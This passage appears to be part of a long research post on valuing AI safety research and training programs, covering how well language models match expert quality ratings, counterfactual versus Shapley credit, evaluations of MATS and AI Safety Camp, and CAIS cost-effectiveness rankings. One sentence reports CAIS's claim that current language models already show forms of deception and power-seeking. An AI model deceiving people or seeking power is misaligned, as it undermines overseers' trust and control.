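In the first three rows, the models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. The second row slightly overstates the models' agreement because it compares each model with the average of two experts, which contains less noise than one person's scores. Klotzbücher and colleagues correct for this. The same correction would lower the *IdeaScientist* range to roughly 0.45 to 0.52, a little below the human figure. The third row is based on only 50 human judgements of ten pairs.

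The 0.44 for GPT-5 Pro is a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the papers. With the ordinary correlation, which also reflects the size of the differences, the human figure is 0.57 and GPT-5 Pro's is 0.34. Klotzbücher and colleagues found that when people rated a paper very highly or very harshly, the model's ratings were closer to the middle. That does limited harm to a ranking but more to an additive unit, which depends on how far the best papers are from the rest.

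Some measures of agreement favor raters who score every paper near the middle. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measures a model's agreement as 1 minus the average gap between its score and the human average, with scores from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 0.88 on papers submitted to a machine learning conference, while individual reviewers got 0.84. But if three papers deserve 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a reviewer who is always off by 0.15 gets 0.85, while a rater who gives them all 0.5 without reading them gets 0.93.

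Results also vary between models and tasks. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that, on 50 conference papers, one model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score and another's had a correlation of about zero. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), the models' overall scores for grant proposals had an average correlation of 0.34 with each other but only 0.22 with reviewers' scores. Models that agree more with each other than with people may share mistakes, which averaging scores from more of these models would not remove.

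The evidence is less favourable for AI safety. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for critiques of arguments, which matter in the more philosophical parts of the field. On the paper's measure of error, GPT-5 differed from one expert's first ratings by 0.206, while those ratings differed from the final average of several raters by only 0.126.

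The 77% human figure in the AI safety test should be read with caution because it covers only pairs on which a researcher was confident after discussion and saw a gap of at least two points. The models had no such discussion. After a reader raised this in a comment on *TASTE*, one of its authors agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Some of the models' errors look fixable. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, and when Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question.

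It is also unclear whether matching these researchers is the right goal. Five leading models scored each pair of proposals for importance and novelty. The researchers' preferences correlated with the novelty scores at 0.36 to 0.51, but with the importance scores at only 0.07 to 0.23. The models may be bad at judging importance, but if they aren't, a model trained to copy the researchers would learn to reward novelty more than importance.

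A model's scores can correlate with human ratings even when the model hasn't assessed the research. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and Karlstrøm, 2026) compared AI scores for 58 published articles with a university department's ratings. The correlation was moderate whether the models saw the full text or only the title and abstract, so Langfeldt and colleagues call the scores a guess rather than an evaluation. A score based only on the title and abstract would not change if the methods section contained a serious error.

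## Counterfactual weights and the division of credit

Setting the counterfactual weight requires judging whether anyone else would have done the work, whether it would only have come later, and who shares the credit. Different answers can produce the same weight. With the CAIS models' discount of 20% a year, a weight of 0.5 could mean an even chance that the paper would never have existed otherwise, a delay of about three years, or an equal split between two contributors.

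### One paper, two contributors

Suppose a funder pays for a paper worth 1 QARP, an author writes it, and the paper would not exist if either had dropped out. Each therefore has a counterfactual credit of 1 QARP. Their credits add up to 2 QARPs, although the paper is worth only 1.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends the Shapley value instead, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined:

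| Order of joining | Funder adds | Author adds |
|---|---|---|
| Funder, then author | 0 | 1 |
| Author, then funder | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shapley credit always adds up to the total value, and contributors who make the same difference get the same credit. Credit also doesn't depend on who acted first, so a funder can't wait until the author has committed and then claim all the credit for the paper.

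Counterfactual credit can also add up to less than the total value produced. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time, and if either had never lived, the world would still have had it. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of about 0, whereas the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

If a second funder would have paid for the paper had the first refused, the first funder's counterfactual credit falls to 0. The Shapley value gives the author two thirds and each funder a sixth, so the second funder gets a sixth of a QARP. This split makes no sense for calculating units per dollar, because the second funder spent nothing, though it may be a fair way to share praise.

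The same arithmetic applies to jobs. Sempere imagines a position worth 100 with seven qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. Any one applicant's counterfactual impact is 0, because six others could do the job, and the organization's is 100. The Shapley value gives the organization 87.5 and each applicant about 1.8. (Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4, which are the values for six applicants.)

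Shapley credit depends on how the evaluator counts the contributors. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead to 500,000 more vaccinations. If the government that provides the vaccines counts as one contributor, the charity gets half the credit, and its cost is $0.40 per vaccination. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets an eleventh of the credit, and its cost rises to $2.20 per vaccination. A research program's score could change just as much if a university counts as a department, a supervisor and a computing center instead of as one contributor.

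Sempere argues that people should maximize their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. Together they can pay for project P, worth 15, or they can separately pay for Q and R, worth 10 each. Each donor's counterfactual impact is 15 if they both choose P and 10 if they fund Q and R, so they may settle on P and produce 15 instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value is only 7.5 if they choose P, compared with 10 if they fund Q and R, so donors maximizing it choose Q and R.

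This advice fails when one donor has already paid for half of P and can't get the money back. The second donor can finish P, for a total of 15, or pay for Q, for a total of 10. Finishing P is better, but the second donor's Shapley value is still higher for Q, at 10 rather than 7.5. Donors who can plan together don't need the Shapley value either, because they can compare the totals of 15 and 20 directly.

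A funder choosing its next grant should use counterfactual credit, taking what others will do as given. Shapley credit is useful for adding up the past output of a whole field, where counterfactual credit would count many papers twice.

### Work that would have come later

If a paper would have appeared anyway after a delay, the discount rate gives its counterfactual weight. At 20% a year, a one-year delay would have removed a fifth of the paper's value, so its weight is 0.2. The weight is 0.11 for a delay of six months, 0.36 for two years and 0.67 for five years.

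Acceleration works much the same way for careers. A course that brought in an average scientist who would otherwise never have joined could get credit for all of the roughly 4.5 QARYs in a career that starts today, but for only about 0.9 if the scientist would have joined a year later anyway.

Acceleration matters more if careers in AI safety will be short. For the student in Hazem's calculator, starting a year earlier would raise the career total from 1.7 average years to about 2.5, an increase of nearly half, because it adds a year when the student is more experienced.

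### When a program adds a researcher

A training program can easily count how many of its graduates work in AI safety. But a graduate's job adds to the field only if the graduate would not have entered the field without the program and the employer would not have filled the job equally well with someone else.

Suppose ten graduates of a program get research jobs. Four would have got them anyway. For the other six jobs, the employers would otherwise have hired people who were 80% as productive. The program has added 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 researchers' worth of work, so its counterfactual weight is 1.2 / 10 = 0.12. If the employers would have left those six jobs empty, the weight is 0.6. The weight of 0.12 is too low if the people who would otherwise have been hired went on to do other safety work, because the program's score should include that work too.

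The second condition depends on what the field is short of. In late 2025, MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees said there were many talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them, so organizations mostly hire people who need little supervision. *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* argues the opposite, that important institutions compete fiercely for a small pool of qualified people. Both accounts can be right, because employers can probably find replacements for graduates who still need close supervision, while graduates who can work independently are much harder to replace.

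Even if a program doesn't increase the number of people who end up in jobs, it may also help employers make better hiring choices and spend less time searching. According to the interviews, employers rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, and a fellowship gives them one of these.

New researchers who depend on grants displace other projects. A commenter on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* pointed out that a new project doesn't replace the next-best one. Suppose a funder can afford only its current six projects, which are worth 10, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3. If a new researcher proposes one worth 9, the funder drops the project worth 3, so the gain is 6. Subtracting the value of the next-best project, 8, would give a gain of only 1.

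### The effect of a weight of 0.2 or 0.8

Suppose the graduates of a $1 million fellowship will produce 120 QARYs. A counterfactual weight of 0.2 means they would be expected to produce 96 of those without the fellowship, so its score is 24 QARYs per $1 million. With a weight of 0.8, its score is 96. Graduates of a second $1 million program will produce 60 QARYs, and good evidence supports a weight of 0.8, so that program's score is 48. The fellowship is half as cost-effective as the second program if its weight is 0.2, equally cost-effective if its weight is 0.4, and twice as cost-effective if its weight is 0.8.

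The fellowship's weight could plausibly be 0.2 or 0.8. It would be 0.2 if every graduate would have entered the field a year later without the fellowship, and 0.8 if four fifths would never have entered and the rest would have entered at the same time. The placement rate is the same in both cases, because all the graduates are now doing safety research.

### What programs publish about themselves

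The 2026 audit of 17 talent programs, among them MATS, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot Impact, looked for evidence that could settle such questions. Such programs have received at least $70 million in all. The findings were:

| Evidence | Programs that publish it |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind their claims | 2 |
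| Caveats about method next to the main figure | 2 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |

BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, says that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. According to the audit, the organizations with the most money generally shared the least detail. Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that this is partly a selection effect, since a program that struggles to raise money has more reason to commission an outside evaluation. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in depth several times without publishing the results. Those investigations may be good, but other donors can't use them.

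MATS is among the more open programs. Its alumni survey had a 46% response rate, and 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. If "probably" means a 75% chance and "possibly" means 25%, the weight could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.59, rather than 0.78, depending on how many people chose each answer. At the lower end, MATS would mostly be helping people who would have published anyway. Respondents also had to guess what they would have done without the program, and people who benefited may have been more likely to answer.

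The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. The audit suggests that such motivated people would probably have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people, not its effect on them. That is plausible, but someone might join unpaid because they expect the mentoring to make a big difference. This finding is better evidence about the stipend's effect. MATS offered $15,000 per fellow in summer 2026. If 30% of about 120 fellows would have come without it, roughly $540,000 of the stipends didn't affect who took part.

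Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible and doesn't try to make every hire counterfactual. That is reasonable, but the program would then need to measure time saved. In the survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Even if the first group gained a full year, acceleration would add only about 0.03 to the average weight for publications at a 20% discount. The effect on careers could be much larger, but the survey figures don't show it.

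Kidd also quoted two founders. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland said that the research agenda of his organization, Timaeus, would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. If both are right, MATS has a counterfactual weight of 1 for Apollo and a little over 0.2 for Timaeus's agenda.

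MATS is working on an updated impact analysis. Its newest figures come from a voluntary survey in the third quarter of 2025, which 123 alumni answered. MATS advises reading the results as an upper bound because engaged, successful alumni were more likely to respond. The job figures are hard to interpret because about 95% of the respondents in the analysis count as working at a safety organization and about 81% at a frontier lab, so most must be in both categories.

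The answers about how MATS had helped are more informative. Alumni cited increased skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. The last three can help one applicant get a job ahead of another without adding a researcher to the field. More skill makes a graduate more productive wherever they work, so it is better evidence that MATS added to the field.

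### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people into small teams that work on a research project with a mentor. Its organizers commissioned Arb Research to estimate how many participants had become safety researchers because of the camp. Two of Arb's directors are alumni, so Sam Holton, who had no such connection, led the work.

Arb Research tracked 101 people from three of the camps. Of these, 21 had no AI safety publications beforehand and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project. Holton then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight whose careers had plausibly changed direction. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. The different ways of counting give very different rates:

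| Method | New researchers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Began publishing after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| Began publishing, without prior research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Pivotal, assuming that no non-respondent would say so | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Holton considered 7.9% the most reasonable and settled on a range of 5% to 10%. At $300,000 for 100 participants, each new researcher costs about $14,000 using the highest rate in the table and about $187,000 using the lowest.

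Arb acknowledges that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight people behind the 7.9% may have been about to enter the field anyway. Excluding people with research experience doesn't solve this, because someone can be determined to work on safety without having published anything. It may also exclude real successes, such as an experienced researcher who would otherwise have stayed in another area of AI. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose path had changed and was surprised by the number of clear cases.

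Arb's data also give rough counterfactual weights. Eight of the 21 people who began publishing gives a weight of 0.38. In the survey, 17 respondents were doing at least some AI safety work and four called the camp pivotal, which gives a weight of 0.24. Another eight said the camp had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If each nudge saved a year and all twelve people are among the 17, the weight rises to 0.33.

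The conversion rate strongly affects the camp's score in QARYs. Holton originally estimated 333 QARYs per $1 million. After a commenter on Arb Research's assessment objected, Holton lowered the estimate to about 75 by applying the 20% discount and assuming that only half of the new researchers become scientists. The lower estimate assumes a 10% conversion rate. It would be 12 with the lowest rate in the table and 156 with the highest.

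Adding the camp's score to MATS's would count some achievements twice. The camp's organizers list two founders of Apollo Research among its alumni, and MATS also claims Apollo as a success. If the camp, MATS and the founders were all necessary to Apollo, each has a counterfactual credit of 1 and a Shapley credit of a third. Less prominent careers also overlap, such as that of a commenter on Arb Research's assessment who had attended the camp and then two rounds of MATS.

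### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

Programs reject most applicants and keep their scores, so they already have the data for a better estimate. The audit proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above an admission cutoff with people just below it. Early judgements of a researcher's promise are noisy, so these two groups should be similar except that one got in. The steps are:

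1. Choose an outcome and publish the plan before anyone looks at the data. The audit suggests full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. Retrieve the application scores and the cutoff.
3. Find the outcome for each applicant, admitted or rejected, from public sources such as LinkedIn.
4. Fit a line for how the outcome depends on the score below the cutoff, and another line above it.
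5. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

Suppose the lower line reaches 40% at the cutoff and the upper line starts at 60%. Admission then raises the chance of working in AI safety by 20 percentage points for a borderline applicant. Of every 60 such people who enter the field after the program, 40 would have done so anyway, so the counterfactual weight is 20/60, or 0.33.

A regression discontinuity needs many people near the cutoff. If about half of applicants end up in safety work, even a simple comparison of two groups needs about 390 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in that share. The audit gives cohort sizes of 60 for MATS, 30 for ARENA and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs. MATS has since grown, and its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants, 126 offers and 63 people on the waitlist for summer 2026.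 Comparing everyone who got an offer with everyone on the waitlist would reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more, and a regression discontinuity would need a larger sample to detect the same difference. The audit therefore recommends pooling programs, although a pooled estimate can't show which of them works.

MATS also shows that a program may have no suitable cutoff. It uses a composite score to decide who reaches the last stage, where mentors choose their own fellows. Mentors choose almost nobody from the lowest-scoring tenths at that stage (MATS, 2026). Applicants just above the composite cutoff are therefore hardly more likely to get an offer than those just below it, and comparing them would reveal almost nothing about the fellowship. The waitlist is more promising because people who just missed an offer are probably not much weaker than those who got one. In three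 cohorts, application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows.

Some rejected applicants later get into the same program. In summer 2026, about 26% of applicants to MATS had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* If rejected applicants join a later cohort or a similar fellowship, the measured gap between them and accepted applicants shrinks, and the program looks less useful than it would compared with a world without fellowships. Discouragement can have the opposite effect. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* warns that rejection may lead people to leave AI safety altogether. If so, the near-misses do worse than they would have without the program, which makes the program look better.

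A comparison made too early could miss most of a program's effect on publications. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 26 of 42 fellows in one cohort had published after about two years, compared with 12 of 87 in another cohort after about six months.

An organizer of ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, raised a more basic problem. The program exists mainly for the best three of about 15 participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined, so comparing the 15th candidate with the 16th gives little information about those three. The audit's author replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make more difference to borderline ones. However, if a top researcher is worth 20 borderline ones, speeding up that person's career by one year adds as much as recruiting four borderline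 researchers who would never have joined. This design can help a program decide whether to admit ten more people, but not whether the whole program is worth its cost.

It also leaves the second condition untested. Suppose ten admitted applicants and ten near-misses compete for the same ten jobs. Without the program, each group would get five. With it, the admitted applicants get eight and the near-misses two, so the measured effect is 60 percentage points, although the field still has ten researchers. To find out whether the program added any researchers, an evaluator has to ask employers. The audit suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

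### Randomizing admissions

A lottery among strong applicants would give cleaner evidence than a cutoff, because chance alone would decide who got in. A commenter on the audit, who had experience in global health, proposed a lottery for one round of MATS. Kidd objected that admitting slightly weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time when AGI may be only a few years away. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them accept others. Kidd added that the most important results, such as new organizations, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear.

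The first two objections are strong against randomizing the whole pool but much weaker against a lottery limited to pairs of applicants whom a mentor considers equally good, though there may be few such pairs in any one round. The delay affects every method that follows people's careers, including the alumni surveys that MATS already runs.

Other commenters worried about fairness, since a lottery could turn away the best applicant at a critical point in their career. One answered that selection is already partly luck, and that a program could announce the lottery in advance and give the losers a certificate saying they had qualified.

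The regression discontinuity design avoids all of this by using decisions that programs have already made. Its main risk is that a program could run the analysis privately and release only a favorable result. Publishing the analysis plan first would make that harder, as would having someone record the outcomes without knowing who had been admitted. Programs would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their scores this way.

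## From unit totals to a ranking of programs

CAIS ranked programs by dividing the QARYs each was expected to add by its cost. The table shows the 2023 results for seven real programs. The two middle columns are calculated from the models' participant numbers.

| Program | Budget | Cost per participant | QARYs per participant | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | $80,000 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
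| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | $6,000 | 0.1 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | $2,300 | 0.3 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | $2,100 | 0.7 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | $300 | 0.1 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $110,000 | $190 | 0.6 | 3,300 |
| Social at the same conference | $5,200 | $17 | 0.5 | 29,000 |

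The top score is about 6,000 times the bottom one, and nearly all of that difference comes from cost. Cost per participant differs by a factor of nearly 5,000, while QARYs per participant differ by a factor of about 6. Sorting the programs by cost per participant alone would produce the same ranking.

According to the models, a person who attends the social adds slightly more research than a high school student on an $80,000 fellowship. This is because most of the students will never become researchers and the rest won't start for years, while the social attracted so many professors that the average attendee counts as 2.2 scientists.

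But the social's score of half a QARY per person depends on a very small assumed shift in what attendees work on, which nobody measured. Even if the shift were 170 times smaller than assumed, the social would still match a grant that pays an able scientist to study trojans. The shift could also be zero, which would make the social's score zero.

CAIS ran the three programs for professionals and may have been optimistic about them, although it also ran MLSS, which scored badly. The organizers of Atlas were too busy to check the assumptions about their program, so CAIS tried to make those assumptions generous. Atlas mainly taught rationality, but the models count only technical safety research.

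### What the next dollar buys

The score of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million is an average for one $5,200 event, so it doesn't mean that $1 million spent on socials would produce 29,000 QARYs. At $17 a head, spending that much would require about 60,000 attendees, far more than the conference has. A funder with money left over needs the marginal figure, the number of QARYs the next dollar would add.

CAIS's results allow a rough estimate of this for the workshop. A hypothetical version with $75,000 less in prize money costs $35,000 and produces 250 QARYs, compared with 360 for the real one. The last $75,000 therefore bought 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million. That is less than half the workshop's average and about a fifth of the rate for the first $35,000. It is well above the average for the stipends, so the workshop still ranks above them.

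The social may not keep its lead over the workshop if programs are ranked by marginal cost-effectiveness. *My cost effectiveness unit*, a March 2026 post by a donor adviser, estimates that average cost-effectiveness is generally 1.5 to 50 times marginal cost-effectiveness. That would give the social a marginal score between 580 and 19,000. At the low end, an extra dollar for the social would do less than an extra dollar of prize money for the workshop.

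CAIS also expects the social to scale worse than the workshop and concludes that a funder with a large budget should probably support several programs. However, CAIS recommends scepticism about its curves for how attendance grows with spending, because they are partly based on intuition. The social's score is also fragile at small budgets, since about half of the $5,200 is a fixed cost and a rise in wages could use up the money meant for attendees.

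Some grantmakers explicitly consider what additional funding would achieve. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says the fund considers how a project would use more money, because a researcher who does good work with $100,000 might not be able to use millions productively.

### Research now or research later

The research discount rate has little effect on the ranking of the professional programs, because they all influence research straight away. It matters much more when a funder compares them with student programs.

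CAIS justifies its 20% discount by noting that new subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first. One more person makes a much bigger difference to a field of 3 researchers than to a field of 300, and early researchers can influence what everyone else works on. CAIS suggests that if research on the inner workings of models had started a year earlier, that field might now have 20% more researchers. CAIS considers even a 30% discount plausible, and a shorter time until very powerful AI would raise the rate further.

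The opposing view is that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts, which only the future can supply. Someone who holds it might think research a year from now is worth 20% *more* than research today. Over eight years, roughly the time a third-year undergraduate needs to finish a PhD, the two views diverge a great deal:

| View | One research year today equals, in eight years' time |
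|---|---|
| Research loses 20% of its value each year | 1 / 0.8⁸ ≈ 6 research years |
| Research gains 20% each year | 1 / 1.2⁸ ≈ 0.23 research years |

The two answers differ by a factor of about 26. CAIS replies that existing language models already show forms of deception and power-seeking, so researchers can study small versions of the later problems now. It adds that benchmarks remain useful even if the design of AI systems changes.

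CAIS's growth argument is strongest for a topic that hardly anyone studies. In an established field, one extra researcher this year won't make the field 20% larger next year. Exponential growth also ends, and if a field levels off at 1,000 researchers, starting a year earlier gets it there sooner but doesn't make it permanently bigger. Yet the models apply the same 20% rate every year for 60 years, so a year of research done 20 years from now is worth about 1% as much as one done today.

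A small change in the discount rate can reverse some rankings. The Trojan Detection Challenge scores 390 and the stipends score 340. As a rough approximation, suppose the competition affects research from today and the stipends affect research from year 8. At a discount rate of 15%, the competition's score rises to about 530 and the stipends' score to about 760. At 30%, they fall to about 240 and 70. A funder would have to be confident about the discount rate to within a few percentage points to say which program is better.

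The workshop and the social have much larger leads and stay ahead under moderate changes. But CAIS found that the stipends overtake every other program at very low discount rates, where later research is worth more than current research. Among the student programs, the university group ranks first at very high discount rates, because some of its members are already PhD students, and ties for last at very low ones.

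### Adding AI Safety Camp to the table

People who see a table like this want to know where other programs would rank. The first estimate for AI Safety Camp was 333 QARYs per $1 million. Holton described this as similar to CAIS's estimate for MLSS, but MLSS scores 19. It is the stipends that have a similar score, at 340.

The table below starts from that estimate and applies Holton's two later corrections, then a delay that Holton mentioned but left out. The last row uses the lower end of Arb Research's range for the share of participants who become researchers:

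| Assumption | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Ten discounted years for every $30,000 | 333 |
| Ten calendar years, discounted at 20% | 149 |
| Only half become scientists, and the others count for nothing | 74 |
| They enter the field three years from now | 38 |
| 5% of participants become researchers instead of 10% | 19 |

The final figure equals the score for MLSS, so the comparison in Holton's original comment may be about right after all. But if the camp's researchers all worked on trojans instead of the reference topic, 19 would become 190, which is higher than the student group's score, so the camp could rank almost anywhere among the student programs.

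### Ratios instead of totals

A ranking by totals discards some of what an evaluator knows. Suppose workshop A is worth 5 to 500 QARYs and workshop B is worth 10 to 1,000. Almost all of the uncertainty may come from one question that affects both workshops equally, such as how valuable research on trojans is. The evaluator could then be confident that B is 1.5 to 3 times as good as A, even though the intervals mostly overlap.

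Relative value functions keep this information by storing the ratio between every pair of items, with its uncertainty. The evaluator doesn't have to make every comparison, because some ratios can be calculated from others. Suppose workshop B is worth 2 times workshop A, paper D is worth 3 times paper C, and A is worth 20 times C. Then B is worth 2 × 20 / 3, or about 13, times D. Only the comparison between workshop A and paper C is difficult, and its wide interval doesn't affect the comparisons between the two workshops or between the two papers.

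The table is useful because it records which uncertainties cancel. If all the ratios were exact and consistent, any one column would be enough to calculate the others. Sempere credits Ozzie Gooen, who has worked on such tables, with pointing out another advantage. If evaluators change their minds about the final unit, for instance by moving from QALYs to fractions of the future, the ratios between similar projects should change less than the totals.

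The same idea helps to judge how large a lead has to be before a funder should trust it. *My cost effectiveness unit* gives a rule for estimates made by multiplying independent inputs. If each of *n* inputs has a 50% chance of being within a factor *q* of the truth, and the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, then the ratio between two programs has a 50% chance of being within this factor of its estimate:

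**q^√(2n)**

With four inputs and a factor of 1.3, the result is 2.1, so a program that looks 2.1 times as good as another has a 75% chance of being better.

CAIS's inputs are much less certain. Suppose the evaluations of the social and the workshop have six inputs each, and every input is uncertain by a factor of 3. If all the inputs are independent, the ratio between the two programs' totals is uncertain by a factor of 45, and the social has only about a 65% chance of being better despite its ninefold lead. If the two evaluations share four of the six inputs, as they share the role weights and discount rate, those four roughly cancel. With two inputs left for each program, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 9, and the social's chance rises to about 75%.

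### Exchange rates between research and everything else

QARYs give no value to work by lobbyists, politicians or journalists. CAIS suggested that a funder could set an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, to avoid paying very different prices for the same benefit.

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* collected rates of this kind from a blog's readers who had experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking. It uses 50 of the 61 responses, after excluding mainly people who failed a comprehension question. The unit was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a program like MATS, and the median respondent valued that researcher at $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker. The survey's author rounded this to $100,000. On the median answers, an improvement of five percentage points in US AI policy was worth about as much as any one of these:

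- $8.1 million for a good grantmaker
- 13 technical AI academics
- 32.5 people who make good explanatory videos
- 93 typical policy specialists, or about four extraordinary ones

One commenter found this far too pessimistic about policy, given how much power the US government has over AI companies. Another replied that influential think tanks ask for $2 million to $5 million, so $8 million might buy such an improvement. A third thought the disagreement was mostly about what "5%" means. The survey's author agreed that its definition of the figure was poor.

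The $125,000 implies 8 researchers per $1 million, which is worth 36 QARYs if each is an average scientist who starts now on the reference topic, with a career worth 4.5 QARYs. A funder who accepts the survey's median should therefore prefer the stipends, at 340 QARYs per $1 million, to giving the money to a good grantmaker. But if all 8 researchers would study trojans, the grantmaker's figure rises to 360, slightly more than the stipends.

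A commenter involved with MATS said that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort. But the survey asked about a typical graduate, and critics replied that an additional one would be weaker, so expanding MATS may be a worse deal than the lower cost suggests. The first commenter thought the drop in quality was small, because mentors look for different things and rarely compete for the same applicants.

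*My cost effectiveness unit* covers an even wider range of options. A score of 1 means $5 billion would improve the expected value of the future by 1%. On this scale, the future's current expected value is 100, and its value if the sun exploded now is 0. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI takes over, and the future would be worth nothing if it did. All the expected value then comes from the other 60%, so reducing the risk by one percentage point raises the expected value by 1/60, or about 1.67%.

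The post works through several examples, partly with placeholder numbers:

| Option | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| More money for AI safety nonprofits | 1 | The next dollar |
| A $50 million political fund for AI safety | 5 | The average dollar |
| A congressional candidate who champions AI safety | 75 | The next dollar |

The political fund scores five times as high as the nonprofits, but the two scores measure different things. In the same example, all the nonprofits together improve the future by 2% a year for $1 billion, an average score of 10. By average score, the nonprofits are twice as good as the political fund.

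Most of the difficulty is in deciding how much a given achievement improves the future. The post's author uses private estimates for this and says they can't be published, so readers can check the arithmetic but not the judgements that matter most. A commenter wanted other people to publish their own estimates, noting that the six researchers in Sempere's 2022 experiment had disagreed widely. The post's author thinks most people are so bad at choosing such numbers that their errors would be larger than the true differences between options.

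### Estimating risk reduction directly

Sempere's estimate for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) skips research units altogether. It follows one route by which the organization could matter, which is that DeepMind builds AGI in Britain before 2030 and handles it better because of GovAI's work. Sempere gave each step a single number, then a range with a 90% chance of containing the truth. The published totals don't match the inputs:

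| Step | Single number | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% |
| It is built in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| DeepMind builds it | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| GovAI raises the chance that it goes well | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points |
| **Risk reduction, as published** | **0.081 points** | **0.52 points** |
| **Risk reduction, recalculated** | **0.162 points** | **about 0.05 points** |

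Multiplying the single numbers gives 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 0.162 percentage points, exactly twice the published figure. Sempere probably also multiplied by the initial 50% chance that AGI goes well. This would be correct if GovAI improved that chance by a twentieth, to 52.5%, but Sempere writes that it rises to 55%.

The product of the ranges averages about 0.05 percentage points, a tenth of the published 0.52, so a decimal point may have been misplaced. The figure appears as 0.72 later in the same essay. Switching to ranges made GovAI look six times better in the published calculation, but it makes GovAI look about three times worse once the arithmetic is corrected.

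The recommendation holds despite these errors. Sempere used a price of $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction, so even 0.05 points are worth $500 million to $5 billion, far more than GovAI's budget. The errors would make a comparison with another organization that scored 0.1 points unreliable, because the published figures put GovAI either slightly behind it or well ahead.

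Spelling out the steps lets anyone find such mistakes with a calculator, but the 5 points are much harder to check. Sempere based them mostly on GovAI's Allan Dafoe having become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind, and thought a better estimate might be anywhere from below 0.5 to above 5. The 12% is also a 2022 guess. With a 50% chance of AGI before 2030 instead, the single-number estimate would be 0.68 points.

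The average of the ranges depends heavily on unlikely cases. The median product is about 0.011 percentage points, a fifth of the average. The research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) found the same pattern on a larger scale in its model for comparing causes. Extreme values of a few deeply uncertain inputs mostly determine the model's estimate of the long-run value of reducing existential risk. Ranking programs in QARYs avoids those inputs, but the relevance weights can be nearly as uncertain.

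### What funders say they use

Several funders say they estimate cost-effectiveness, but there seems to be no public record of a grant that depended on a QARP or QARY score. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* says that the organization compares grants within each cause by expected impact per dollar, that its methods vary with the kind of work, and that its estimates are never exact. Longview Philanthropy advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. In a September 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a Longview representative said that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates, with a method somewhat different from GiveWell's.

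Others rely on the judgement of specialists. Giving What We Can lists the Transformative AI Fund, launched in August 2026, as a supported program on its *Effective Altruism Funds* page, although it has not evaluated the fund. Its reason is that specialised grantmakers are generally the best choice in a fast-changing field where impact is hard to measure.

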